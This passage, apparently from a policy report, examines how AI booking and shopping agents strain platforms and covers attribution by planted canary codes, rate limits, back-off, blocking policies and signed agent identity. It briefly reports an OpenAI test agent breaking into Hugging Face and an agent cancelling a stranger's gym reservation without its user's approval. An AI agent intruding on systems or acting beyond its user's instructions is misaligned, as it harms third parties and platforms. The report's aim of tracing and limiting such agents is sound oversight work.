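In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) use the term "agent attribution" for finding the person or company responsible for an agent. They explain that the affected service can see what the agent did, while the company that runs the agent's language model has the account details but cannot tell which of its many sessions caused the disruption.

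This happened in 2026, when an agent from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test. Hugging Face could not tell from the traffic that it came from OpenAI, and nobody could identify the source until the two investigations were connected.

The paper divides harm by the intention of the agent's operator. It sorts intentional harm by target: computer systems, individuals, groups, shared resources such as open encyclopedias, and other AI systems. Unintentional harm can come from the agent, for example when it pursues its goal too aggressively, from an operator who sets it up badly, or from text on a web page that misleads it.

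One of the paper's hypothetical examples is close to the booking problem. An operator misconfigures an agent that monitors prices, and it sends millions of queries an hour to another company's API, which slows the service for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but not the account behind it. Even one million queries an hour (278 a second) is 5,000 times the rate reported in the Resy case.

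### Tracing an agent with planted text

The researchers propose planting something recognisable, which they call a canary, in what the agent reads. On a booking site, the platform could add a random reference code to the next page it sends to a troublesome visitor. The agent would pass the page to its language model, so the code would end up in the model company's logs. An authorised body, such as the police or the platform's own abuse team, would then give the model company the code and the time the agent read it. The company would search sessions from around that time to find the account. It could then warn the user or suspend the agent without showing the platform anyone else's sessions.

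Chocron and colleagues tested this on simulated conversations, on web pages from a public archive, and on an agent solving 15 security puzzles. When a code reached the model, a simple text search always found it. Codes sometimes got lost earlier because many agents shorten a page before the model reads it. Codes in visible text survived best, and the eight most durable kinds still got through more than 60% of the time when another language model had extracted the page's content.

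Codes work less well by phone, where speech recognition may garble them. For calls, the paper's method instead plants a combination of traits, such as a topic, a tone and a habit of speech, and trains software to recognise them in the logs. In written conversations with five planted traits, when at least three had to match, the method found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. With 10,000 conversations in progress, that is about 150 false matches for one correct one. Planting nine traits and requiring at least six to match reduces the false matches to about 20, but the method then finds only 79% of the marked conversations. The paper therefore treats the result as a list of candidates for staff to review.

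The method works only if the model company keeps logs and cooperates, and it cannot trace an agent whose language model runs on its owner's hardware. The agent also has to read the planted text, so a restaurant that discovers a burst of bookings the next morning cannot use the method unless the agent returns. The tests did not use a real company's logs or a live service.

If a booking agent writes a script to check for tables, it doesn't send each page to the language model, so a code in those pages may never reach the logs. And if a start-up builds its agent on another company's model, the trace leads to the start-up's account, and the start-up then has to search its own records for the diner.

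### The November 2026 outages

A successful trace identifies who sent a request but doesn't establish whether the request caused the failure. A run of American outages in November 2026 shows how easily people blame AI before anyone has established a cause. Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide on Thursday, November 12. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the country. The following Monday, JPMorgan Chase's banking systems were disrupted for hours, and United Airlines briefly delayed departures.

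That evening, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that he believed AI had caused the failures. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mullin was relaying an unnamed technology industry contact's theory that programs that write and repair code were overwhelming slower systems. In the same interview, he called the incidents "all individually unrelated" and said he was 98% certain they were not a cyberattack.

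The organisations gave separate explanations. Chase blamed a software bug, and an FBI official traced the failure to a software release from that Monday. Microsoft attributed its problem to a bug introduced in July, along with more traffic and less server capacity, and said AI agents were not involved. The FAA said a flood of data had destabilised old air traffic control equipment, but on November 17 it was still investigating the root cause with its contractor L3Harris. United said only that it had a technology problem.

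Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking and reported that the outages were probably unconnected. Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about outages, received nearly six million problem reports that week, the most in a year. But there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, when five is typical. If five a month occur independently and at random, about one in 19 five-day periods will have three or more, or nearly four periods a year. A cluster like this can therefore occur without a common cause.

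Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, doubts that the companies have been fully candid, and they have reasons to protect their reputations. But "AI did it" could mean that AI wrote faulty code, that hackers used AI, or that agents sent too much traffic, and each would leave different evidence. Software change logs, for example, could confirm that AI wrote faulty code without supporting the other two explanations. Restaurateurs who blame Muse are relying on timing, since their trouble began when it launched.

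### A study that could settle the question

Booking platforms already have most of the data needed to measure the effect of agents. A study could compare restaurants that are usually full in the weeks before and after Muse's British launch on November 24, 2026. Data from the same weeks in a country where Muse was not available would show what else was changing.

For example, the share of tables left empty might rise from 4% to 6% in Britain, and from 4% to 5% in the other country. The extra rise of one percentage point would be the estimated effect of the launch. This method does not require identifying individual agents, so detection errors cannot distort it. It assumes that British restaurants would otherwise have followed the same trend as those in the other country, which is doubtful just before Christmas. Data from the previous year would help to check this.

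A ban on agents offers another way to measure the disruption they cause, but a simple before-and-after comparison could overstate their effect. Platforms are likely to impose bans after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably be better anyway. An experiment that blocks agents at randomly chosen places and times avoids this problem.

The platform should block agents in randomly chosen restaurants or cities rather than for randomly chosen diners, because diners compete for the same tables and blocking one diner's agent helps the others. Choosing whole cities is safer, because agents blocked at one restaurant may move to its neighbour and make the difference between the two look too large. Neither method would measure the effect on page speed, because restaurants in different cities share the same servers. To measure that, the platform would have to block agents everywhere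 on randomly chosen days.

Detecting a rise in empty tables from 5% to 6% takes about 8,000 tables in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For restaurants with 40 tables a night, that is 200 restaurant evenings per group. The number needed may be several times higher, because a storm or a train strike empties many tables at once, but a large platform could still collect the data within weeks.

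Researchers should also record who gets the tables. If blocking agents lets more people book by hand but just as many tables stay empty, the agents had been taking tables from those people for their own users. If fewer tables stay empty, the agents had been holding tables that went unused. The experiment would probably understate both effects, because a platform can block only the agents it recognises.

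Booking platforms have a commercial interest in the findings. OpenTable gains diners from its partnerships with AI companies, and Resy has to justify its suspensions. Outside researchers should therefore choose the measures in advance and publish the results whatever they are. Phone calls would need separate data, because booking logs don't record callers who got a busy signal. Phone companies could supply the number of these calls at a sample of restaurants, and hosts could note which of the callers they spoke to turned out to be AI agents.

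## Technical limits on agent requests

A platform can limit how often clients send requests, even if it doesn't know which clients are agents. Agent providers can reduce the load further because they know what their users are waiting for and can often get the same answer with far fewer requests.

### How a rate limit works

Many rate limits use a token bucket. Each client has a bucket that holds at most b tokens and refills at r tokens a second. (These tokens are unrelated to the pieces of text that language models process.) Each request uses one token, and the platform refuses a request when less than one token is left.

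Suppose b is 10 and r is one token every six seconds. A diner who searches a month of dates on a system like Yelp's sends eight requests and has two tokens left, and 48 seconds later the bucket is full again. A program that sends a request every second gets answers to its first eleven requests, because the bucket gains a token while the program is sending them. The platform refuses the twelfth, and from then on answers one request in six.

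Over T seconds, a client can get at most b + rT answers. Here that is 610 in an hour, so the agent in the Resy case, which made 200 requests an hour, would never be refused. A larger bucket that refills more slowly suits a booking site better. With 30 tokens and one new token a minute, a person can click quickly for a while and then leave, but an agent making 200 requests an hour gets at most 90 answers in the first hour and 60 in each hour after that.

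*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for giving AI agents access to software tools, describes a simpler rule. The server counts the requests it has accepted from a client over a set period and refuses more once the count reaches a limit. A client limited to 60 requests an hour could send them all in the first minute but would then have to wait 59 minutes, whereas a token bucket would let it continue at the refill rate.

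The standard refusal is status code 429, "Too Many Requests". The platform can add a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait or the time to come back. With a token bucket, the wait in seconds is the missing part of a token divided by r. When the program in the example sends its twelfth request, it is a sixth of a token short, so it needs to wait one second. If the platform gives no time, *OpenPort Protocol* requires clients to back off instead of retrying at once.

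Giving every agent the same retry time can create a new burst. If a platform tells 300 agents to come back in a minute, all 300 requests arrive together. Spreading the retries evenly over two minutes reduces the rate to 2.5 requests a second. The small booking site from the overload example, which already gets 15 of the 20 requests a second it can handle, would then answer in 0.4 seconds on average.

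### Whose requests to count

A limit per account restricts one diner's overactive agent, but it doesn't apply to anyone who searches without logging in. A limit per network address covers those visitors, but it may also restrict the wrong people, since an office or a mobile network can send many people's traffic from one address.

Agents make limits on requests per address even less reliable. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested the services that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use to fetch web pages when a customer asks a question. Anthropic's requests came from only 47 addresses, so a strict limit per address could block one customer because of other customers' requests. xAI's 8,286 requests came from 7,774 addresses, so even a limit of one request per address would have blocked only 512 requests.

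A limit per agent provider caps the combined load from thousands of users who each make a reasonable number of requests. It works only if the platform can identify the provider reliably, and one busy user can exhaust the allowance for all the others unless each account also has its own limit.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes limits like these as the normal way to treat agents, instead of blocking them all. An anonymous personal agent would get the same limited free access as an anonymous human visitor, and a logged-in agent would get the access its user's subscription allows. On a booking platform, a diner and the diner's agent could share one request limit, so using an agent would not double the diner's allowance.

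### Caching, waiting rooms and reserved capacity

The list of free tables changes with every booking, so it is awkward to cache, but a copy that is five seconds old is usually good enough for a search. Suppose 180 agents each ask about the same restaurant, evening and party size every 18 seconds. Together they send ten requests a second, but if the platform reuses each answer for five seconds, it queries its database only about once every five seconds. It still sends ten replies a second, but each takes very little work. Some diners will choose a table that someone else has just booked, so the platform has to check the live data when it places a hold.

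Caching saves fewer lookups when people search for different dates and party sizes. With 30 evenings and eight party sizes there are 240 possible searches, and if the same ten requests a second are spread evenly over them, the platform still does about 8.3 lookups a second. Caching a restaurant's whole month as one record would avoid this. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the share of requests that a cache could not answer doubled once AI traffic reached a quarter of the total.

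When bookings open at a set time, a platform can use a virtual waiting room, a simple page that holds visitors and lets them into the booking site at a steady rate. Suppose 300 visitors arrive at 9am on the small site and each needs three requests to book. If the waiting room admits one visitor a second, the load rises from 15 to 18 requests a second, and the site keeps working. If the restaurant has released 20 tables, they may be gone within half a minute, and the page can then show a sold-out notice to everyone still waiting, without letting them into the site.

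A waiting room that admits people in order of arrival still favours agents, which can arrive within the first millisecond and wait as long as necessary. The platform can remove that advantage by randomly ordering everyone who is waiting when the tables are released. With either method, it has to limit each account to one place.

Customers who already have a booking need to reach the venue even when searches overwhelm the site. A platform can set aside part of its capacity for changes and cancellations, say two of the small site's 20 requests a second. This also helps diners who are still looking, because a customer who can't get through to cancel leaves a table empty.

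Reserving capacity works badly at a small scale. In the earlier example of two phone lines and twenty calls an hour, 20% of callers find both lines busy. Suppose four of those calls come from customers with bookings. If the restaurant reserves one line for them, 17% of them still find it busy, and 44% of the other callers find their line busy. A queue that puts customers with bookings first would serve them better without leaving a line idle.

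Chen and colleagues make a similar suggestion for websites. Each request would carry a label marking it as essential or exploratory, so that an overloaded server could answer the essential ones first. Agents competing for a table would have an incentive to mark all their requests as essential, so a booking platform should set the priorities itself, for example by processing confirmations before searches.

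### Back-off with random delay

Exponential back-off doubles an agent's wait after each failed or refused request, for example from one second to two, four and eight, usually up to a maximum.

Doubling the wait between retries does little on its own if many agents fail together. Suppose 300 agents send a request at 9:00:00 to a site that answers 20 requests a second and refuses the rest. The 280 refused agents all retry one second later, the remaining 260 retry two seconds after that, and so on. The site answers only 20 agents in each burst, so the last 20 need fourteen retries. Because the waits keep doubling, those agents get their answer after about four and a half hours, and the site is idle for nearly all of that time.

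The remedy is for each agent to wait a random time between zero and the current maximum, a technique called jitter. By the fifth retry the maximum is 16 seconds, so even if all 300 agents were still trying, their requests would arrive at about 19 a second, which the site can handle. In practice many agents succeed earlier, and nearly all would have an answer within about half a minute. No agent needs to know how many others there are, because the range keeps widening until the request rate is low enough.

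*Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) explains the technique to users of Amazon's cloud service, AWS. According to a note added in 2023, most of AWS's software development kits now support it. But AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) tells developers never to assume that a library backs off, and to test that it does.

*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) catalogues five kinds of fault in programs that call language models, including failure to limit timeouts and retries. The software behind *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), a test of agents on financial research, does limit retries. It backs off with random delays and stops after eight attempts to retry. Both works concern requests to a model company's servers, which refuse requests from customers who exceed their limits. A developer who handles those refusals well may still not consider how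 an agent's requests affect a restaurant's website.

Back-off spreads out a short burst of requests but only postpones them, so it can't fix a lasting excess of demand. It also has no effect on ordinary polling, because those requests succeed.

### Budgets and stopping rules

A request budget limits polling directly by capping the number of requests an agent may make for one task. If a provider allows 500 requests for a dinner ten days away, an agent that checks every 18 seconds will use them up in two and a half hours. An agent that checks every half hour will use 432 in the first nine days. The remaining 68 are enough to check every five minutes for almost six hours on the last day, when other diners are most likely to cancel.

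The budget of 500 requests has to cover everything the agent sets in motion, including any script it writes to check for tables and any other agents it hands the task to. Otherwise a script can keep running after the agent has finished. The provider also needs rules for stopping the requests early if the user books somewhere else, the time of the meal passes, or several requests in a row are refused.

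Before checking repeatedly for a table over a long period, the agent can ask the user whether it is worth doing, and offer the restaurant's waiting list or a similar restaurant with free tables. Asking does no harm, because no table is on hold while the user decides. Some users will choose another restaurant. Most who want the table will probably say yes, because the checking requires no effort from them, so the interval the agent proposes between checks matters more than whether it asks.

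A venue could publish the limits it wants agents to follow. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file called agent-permissions.json, in which a site lists what agents may click or submit, how often, and when a person must confirm. A travel site could let an agent check seats freely but require the user's approval before a booking. Marro, Chan and colleagues write that "harm often emerges from scale rather than intent", and they list booking interfaces among the sites most likely to benefit from the file.

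Marro and colleagues also wrote a software library that lets the agent's browser check these rules before each click, so that forbidden clicks never reach the site. Using the library is optional, but the researchers expect developers of popular agent software to turn such checks on by default, because agents that follow the file's rules are less likely to get blocked.

*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes making agents solve a reasoning puzzle to gain access, which takes their language models a lot of computing. An agent provider that charges users a fixed price would then have a reason to pace its agents, since every puzzle would raise its costs. Existing coding and maths problems did not meet the paper's requirements for such puzzles. The platform would also have to distinguish agents from people, so that people making their own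 bookings would not have to solve the puzzles.

### One check for many users

A provider can reduce its requests most by combining those of its users. If 180 users of one provider are waiting for a table at the same restaurant, separate agents that each check every 18 seconds would send ten requests a second. A single shared check at the same interval sends about 0.06 requests a second and finds a cancelled table just as quickly.

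If the users want different evenings, the shared check can cover a month with eight requests on a system like Yelp's, sending about 0.44 requests a second. Checking for four party sizes would raise this to 1.8, still less than a fifth of the original load. The provider can share only what every visitor would see, so tables that a restaurant offers to particular account holders would need separate checks.

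Once the shared check finds a table, the provider has to decide which agents to notify. If it notifies all 180, they all try to book at once, and 179 fail. It could instead offer the table to one user at a time, in the order they joined or at random, but it would then be running a private waiting list without the restaurant's agreement.

Providers' search services already share fetched pages across accounts. Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services about a test page from one account and then from another, and each service answered the second question without fetching the page again. But the copies were far too old for booking. OpenAI kept them for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic and xAI gave outdated answers for a day or more.

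The test sites' instructions on how long to keep a copy of a page had almost no effect on how often AI companies fetched it again. The exception was Anthropic, which from mid-October 2026 fetched pages marked "no-store" again for every question. If a booking site uses this mark, Claude will give diners more up-to-date answers but also send the site more requests.

### Alerts from the platform

A booking platform can detect when a table comes free and alert the people waiting, so they don't have to keep checking. Even a shared check every 18 seconds takes 4,800 requests a day. An alert system like Resy's Notify requires no repeated checks. When a diner cancels, it sends one message to each person on the list.

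But alerts prompt all the agents to act at once. Suppose the 180 agents switch from polling to alerts, leaving the small site with only the ten requests a second that come from people. When a table becomes free, all 180 agents respond within a second, and the site needs about 18 seconds to clear the backlog. Only one agent gets the table. If the other 179 then search for other evenings, the rush continues.

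Sending alerts in stages avoids this. The platform could alert ten people at a time, two minutes apart, which would take 34 minutes to reach the last group if nobody accepted. It could also hold the table for one person for ten minutes and then move on to the next. Both methods work for a table that comes free more than a week ahead but are too slow for one that comes free an hour before dinner.

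Agents will stop polling only if polling no longer gets them the table sooner. If a cancelled table appears in ordinary searches at the same moment the platform emails the waiting list, an agent that checks every few seconds can book it before someone on the list opens the email. The platform can prevent this by keeping the table out of search results until the people on the waiting list have had a chance to book it.

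### What providers promise and what their software does

Providers have published little on how fast booking agents should send requests, and most of what exists covers crawlers. Sites use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages they may read, and can add a Crawl-delay line to ask for a pause between requests. Anthropic supports Crawl-delay and aims for "minimal disruption" under a policy that covers its crawlers and the program that fetches pages for users' questions. A separate Anthropic page describes the browsers that Claude uses to carry out tasks.

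Google slows its crawling when a site returns many errors or refusals. TechWyse's *Google Updates Crawl Budget Documentation With 304 Status Code Recommendation* reports that every site starts with the same cautious limit, which Google raises only while the site stays healthy. An agent provider could limit requests to booking sites in the same way. But Google's *Changelog* shows that in March 2026 it introduced Google-Agent, which carries out tasks for users. Google states that programs acting on a user's request generally ignore robots.txt, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User.

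OpenAI limits Plus subscribers to 40 messages a month with ChatGPT agent and caps how many tasks can run at once, so that the product works well for all users. These limits protect OpenAI's servers more than anyone else's, since a single message can start a task that makes hundreds of requests.

The best evidence on whether such software obeys refusals is a test that Chen and colleagues ran from September to November 2026. They asked each service about pages on two sites they controlled, made the sites return errors, and counted the requests that followed each question. Two of the errors came with a Retry-After header, which gave a wait in seconds for 429 and a wait of ten seconds for 503 (service temporarily unavailable).

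| The site's reply | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 503, wait ten seconds | 3–4 requests | 1 request | 5–7 requests |
| 429, wait the stated time | 1 request | 1 request | 5–7 requests |
| 404, page does not exist | 1 request | 1 request | 4–7 requests |

None of the three services, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, waited as long as the site asked and then tried again. After a 503 error, OpenAI's service retried before the requested ten seconds had passed. After a 429 error, OpenAI's and Anthropic's services gave up, which avoids further load on the site but leaves the user without an answer. xAI's service sent overlapping requests, but these were probably not retries, because it sent about as many when the site returned no error. They still add to the site's load.

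An agent that gives up after a failed request can also harm the venue. After a failed fetch, Anthropic's service kept reporting the page as broken, without checking it again, for up to about 11 hours after the researchers had fixed it. They tested this with a 503 and two other errors but not with a 429. A restaurant whose site refuses requests during a busy minute at 9am could appear offline for the rest of the day, much as Google's listing showed no tables after its calls went unanswered.

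These services fetch pages to answer questions and may behave differently from agents that log in, click and book. There seems to be no comparable public test of Muse, Instinct or Dots.

### When every agent keeps to its limit

Limiting each agent's requests doesn't limit the total. If every agent may send 60 requests an hour, 600 agents can send ten a second, which uses up all the small site's spare capacity even though every agent is within its limit. With 6,000 agents, the platform would have to cut the limit to one request every ten minutes to keep the total the same, and it would have to do so before knowing how many agents will arrive. Bursts are even harder to prevent with individual limits, because 300 agents that each send a single request at 9am would be within almost any such limit.

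A provider can limit the total number of requests its users' agents send to a site by routing them all through one gateway. *HiveMind* (2026) describes such a gateway for agents that share an allowance at a model company. The gateway reads the remaining allowance from each reply and pauses the agents before the allowance runs out. It also limits how many requests can run at once, halving the limit whenever replies are slow or fail and raising it by half a request at a time while replies are prompt. This rule comes from the internet's method of avoiding congestion, which lets many senders share a line without communicating with each other.

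The same design would work for booking sites, but if one agent provider slows its requests, its users lose tables to users of providers that don't. The design also doesn't cover people who run an agent on their own computer, because no company combines their requests.

Only the platform sees all the requests, so only the platform can cap the total. If people send a small booking site 10 requests a second and agents send 30, a platform with a cap of 20 a second has to refuse half of them. If it can't tell people from agents, it refuses half of the people's requests too, and only one person in eight gets through a search, a hold and a confirmation without a refusal. If it could tell them apart, it could answer every request from people and a third of those from agents.

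## Blocking agents or admitting identified ones

A platform that can't tell agents from people can't set separate limits for the two groups. In autumn 2026, several large companies decided to block agents. A ban is quick to announce, but it turns away customers who wanted to book or buy. The alternative is to admit agents that prove which company runs them, and to hold that company to agreed limits.

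### Who blocked agents and why

Faisal reports that Resy banned bots after agents swarmed restaurants on its platform, and links the decision to how often agents can refresh a page. Frequent refreshing can strain servers and is unfair to other diners, because the agent sees a cancelled table before they do.

Airlines and banks gave other reasons. United (2026) announced on November 11 that it would restrict personal agents it had not authorised, on its own digital platforms and through travel agencies. It warned that customers who share a password with an assistant may expose sensitive information, and that the assistant may make unintended purchases, change the account or spend frequent-flyer miles. It also pointed out that a person has to confirm at check-in that the bags contain no banned substances, such as explosives. *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*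 (Southern, 2026) adds that United's new terms require written permission for agents but still let search engines index its public pages.

Delta stopped agents from booking tickets, according to *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026), a summary of an October 17 news report. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab blocked agents from customer accounts, citing security. Users also reported new blocks at the railway company Amtrak. Smalley (2026), in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*, reports that banks and airlines find it increasingly hard to distinguish customers from their AI assistants.

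*What websites blocking AI agents means for your work* (Owen, 2026), citing The Verge, reports that Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Neely suggests that Yelp may be charging for access rather than objecting to agents on principle.

Among retailers, Amazon had cut off Muse by September. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* describes new terms that the cookware and furniture company Williams-Sonoma emailed to its customers in October. The terms bar customers from letting an agent shop for them without the company's written permission. They also require any automated tool to identify itself, and they allow the company to block it even if the customer has authorised it. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that eBay began blocking Muse from browsing in November. eBay's user agreement already prohibited agents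 that place orders without human review.

| Company | What it restricts | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resy | All bots | Agents swarming restaurants and refreshing pages |
| United | Agents without its permission | Account security, unintended purchases, flight regulations |
| Delta | Ticket bookings by agents | None in Neely's summary |
| JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab | Access to customer accounts | Security |
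| Yelp | Agents that don't pay | Sale of data licences |
| Amazon | Muse | None in Neely's summary |
| Williams-Sonoma | Agents without written permission | None in KQED's report |
| eBay | Orders without human review, browsing by Muse | A spokesperson called the approach selective |

Only Resy's reported reason clearly concerns load, and it comes from a second-hand account on a small technology site. United explains its reasons at some length but mentions neither load nor fairness to other customers. These bans are therefore poor evidence that agents are overloading services, even though the bans appeared in the same months as the complaints from restaurants.

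Several companies on the list have a motive to keep competitors out, though none has said that it wants to. Neely argues that a business doesn't want an intermediary that answers its customers' questions, keeps the data and takes part of the profit. Williams-Sonoma has its own shopping assistant, Olive, and Yelp has an assistant that phones restaurants. The security concerns are still real. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation did so without its user's explicit approval, and an airline has good reason to worry about similar mistakes with flights.

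### The customer behind the agent

According to Neely, Meta responded to the blocks on Muse by saying that a company that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. Whether a restaurant loses money this way depends on whether other diners would fill its tables. Suppose a platform blocks agents from booking for six parties, each of which would spend £120. If three of the parties then book by hand, the restaurant loses £360 on a quiet Tuesday, but nothing on a Friday when other diners would take the tables. A platform-wide ban applies on both evenings, although many restaurants might prefer to refuse agents only when they expect to be full.

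Apetrei describes an eBay customer who used Muse for several weeks to compile a daily list of watches for sale, with prices, shipping details and notes on their condition. Then Muse reported that eBay had blocked it. The customer was looking for something to buy, and making a list doesn't break a rule against placing orders without human review. eBay declined to say whether it had introduced new limits, and access was inconsistent as of November 12, so a customer in this position can't easily find out what is allowed.

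#### The locked eBay account

eBay locked the account of Alex Wennerberg, the Instinct user mentioned earlier, because of a security alarm, not a ban on agents. He had just listed an old blazer when eBay's warning arrived. Gazetteer SF reports that eBay also suggested he run antivirus software and change his password on any other account where he used the same one.

eBay's reaction was reasonable given what it could see, because a thief with a stolen password might also post many listings in a hurry. But it sent Wennerberg looking for an intruder who didn't exist. If eBay had been able to recognise Instinct and check that Wennerberg had authorised it, it could have paused the new listings and asked him about them.

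On a booking platform, the same precaution could also hurt restaurants. A locked-out diner with upcoming reservations can't cancel them online and may not bother to phone. The platform can avoid this by suspending searches and new bookings while letting the diner change or cancel existing ones.

#### More checks for people

Blocking can also affect people who don't use agents. Parvez (2026) writes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that detection systems can block an agent because they mistake it for a scraper. Neely predicts that people will have to prove more often that they aren't robots, but neither writer measures how many more checks people now face.

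In the earlier example of a restaurant with 10,000 online visitors, the detection system wrongly flagged 693 people. If each had to pass a ten-second check, the checks would take almost two hours in total. Most people would hardly notice the delay on a quiet afternoon, but someone held up for ten seconds when tables are released at 9am may miss out on one.

### The argument for letting users delegate

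Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case against general bans in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. The group includes philosophers, computer scientists and a law professor, and Boulos works at Imbue, an AI company. They argue that a person entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent. The right belongs to the user, and the agent is only a means of exercising it, like a browser. A website shouldn't normally refuse customers because of the browser they chose, and they argue that the same applies to agents.

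One objection is that companies may already forbid customers to share an account with another person. Pattison and colleagues reply that the other person might otherwise have paid for access, whereas an agent would never be a customer in its own right. This distinction matters more for newspaper subscriptions than for restaurants, which have long accepted bookings from secretaries and hotel concierges.

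To qualify for the proposed right, agents must identify themselves and the people they act for, but where a person could browse anonymously, an agent need only show that somebody has authorised it. Agents must also stay within what their users asked for, so they may not use the task to collect training data for their providers. The proposal would also require platforms to disclose which agents they block and why.

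A platform may still restrict agents to prevent a concrete harm. The paper lists server load, fraud and the privacy of third parties among the legitimate reasons, but not protecting a company's competitive position. Each restriction must actually serve its stated aim, there must be no milder way to achieve that aim, and the drawbacks must not outweigh the benefits.

United's ban would probably be hard to justify under the second part. The rule about dangerous goods is a reason to have a person answer the baggage question, but not to stop an agent from searching for flights. A ban based on server load would not be justified if a rate limit protected the servers just as well. But a platform can set a separate limit for agents only if it can recognise them, so it has a stronger case for refusing agents that hide what they are.

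#### Load, safety and fairness

Pattison and colleagues accept that agents can be expensive to serve. Platforms told them that an agent answering a single query may cause 20 times as much traffic as a person. If 5% of the people on the small booking site from the overload example switched to such agents, the agents would send 10 requests a second and the remaining people 9.5. The site can answer 20 requests a second, so the mean response time would rise from 0.1 seconds to two. However, the platforms have an interest in giving a high figure, and the paper provides no measurements to support it.

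The paper responds to the objection that autonomous agents are dangerous by defending only agents that have verified credentials and act within their users' instructions and in their users' interest. It acknowledges that keeping agents aligned with their users and preventing several of them from colluding or failing together are unsolved problems. The gym case shows how important it is that agents stay within their users' instructions, and why a platform has to check permissions itself.

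The paper also discusses TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Claude that began editing and creating Wikipedia articles in March 2026. Wikipedia banned the agent after volunteers noticed it and it identified itself as an AI. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles, because large numbers of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who review changes. A restaurant with one person answering the phone could make a similar argument about calls from AI agents.

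Their case is weakest for scarce slots. An agent that saves its user an hour of comparing prices may not harm other customers, but when an agent books a sought-after table for its user, another diner doesn't get it. The paper's list of legitimate restrictions doesn't include fairness between customers competing for the same thing. The paper does say that an agent should observe the limits that apply to its user. On a generous reading, this covers speed, since a diner may check for a table but couldn't do so every 18 seconds for a whole day.

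### How a platform can recognise an agent

A digital signature is much harder to fake than a company name in a request, and a platform can use one as follows:

1. The provider creates two matching keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. Before the agent sends a request, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from details such as the platform's address, the provider's address and the time. The request carries these details and the signature.
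3. The platform looks up the provider's public key and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed details or used a different private key.
4. If the check succeeds, the platform knows which provider sent the request and applies the limits it has agreed with that provider.

Someone who copied a signed request could send it again, so the signature should expire within a minute or so. The request can also include a number that the platform accepts only once. If the signature covers the platform's address, one website can't pass the request on to another as its own. The requests that DataDome caught impersonating Meta's crawler would all fail a signature check, because their senders don't have Meta's private key.

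Engineers at Cloudflare and other companies proposed Web Bot Auth to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal builds on an established method of signing web requests, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests in 2025.

A platform can't tell from OpenAI's signature which OpenAI customer is behind a request. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that a website should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who comes through an agent, as if the user had visited in person. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare's customers can now act against a single account behind a shared agent using a "Hashed User ID". Hashing turns an account name into a code that is always the same for that account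 but doesn't reveal the name.

Cloudflare also announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to bring work on agent identity to the IETF, but did not name its members. In late 2026, a platform could verify agent providers that signed their requests, but a common standard for recognising the providers' users was still a proposal. Cloudflare sells tools for admitting and blocking agents, so it would gain from wide adoption.

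#### Agreed limits

Suppose the small booking site agrees to answer up to five requests a second from one provider's agents. People send another ten a second, so the mean response time is only 0.2 seconds even when the provider uses its whole allowance. If a fault makes one user's agent send five requests a second, it can use up the allowance, and the site refuses requests from the provider's other users. With user codes, the site can also limit each user to 60 requests an hour. The faulty agent then averages one answer a minute, a 300th of the allowance, and the other users can use the rest.

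The site could charge for searches instead of refusing them. In August, Cloudflare announced wallets for agents, with an optional identity, and extended paid access beyond crawlers to any kind of caller (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). At a tenth of a penny per request, searching a month of dates on a system like Yelp's would cost 0.8p, while checking every 18 seconds would cost £4.80 a day. An agent provider that charges a fixed subscription would soon look for ways to check less often. But a fee favours users who can afford it, and £4.80 is little compared with the bill at an expensive restaurant.

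#### Permission without a password

Signatures don't remove United's main worry, which is that customers give their passwords to agents. Many websites already avoid this with a standard called OAuth 2.0, which Pattison and colleagues suggest extending to agents. The agent sends its user to the platform's login page, where the user sees what the agent is asking to do, such as search and book, and approves or refuses. If the user approves, the platform gives the agent a digital pass that covers only those actions. The agent never sees the password, and the user can cancel the pass without changing the password.

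An airline could issue passes that cover booking but not check-in, so that the passenger answers the question about explosives. A restaurant platform could limit a pass to two open reservations, which would stop an agent from booking five tables for its user to choose from. These limits hold even if the agent misunderstands its instructions, because the platform enforces them. A pass that covers cancellations also has to be limited to the user's own bookings, a check that the gym's software lacked.

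### Official booking interfaces

Some agents book by agreement with the platform. *ChatGPT can book restaurant reservations for you* (Komando, 2026) describes how ChatGPT finds open tables, books them and joins Yelp waiting lists without the user leaving the chat. OpenTable works with Meta on Muse, but no public document shows whether agents get the same interface and limits as OpenTable's other partners.

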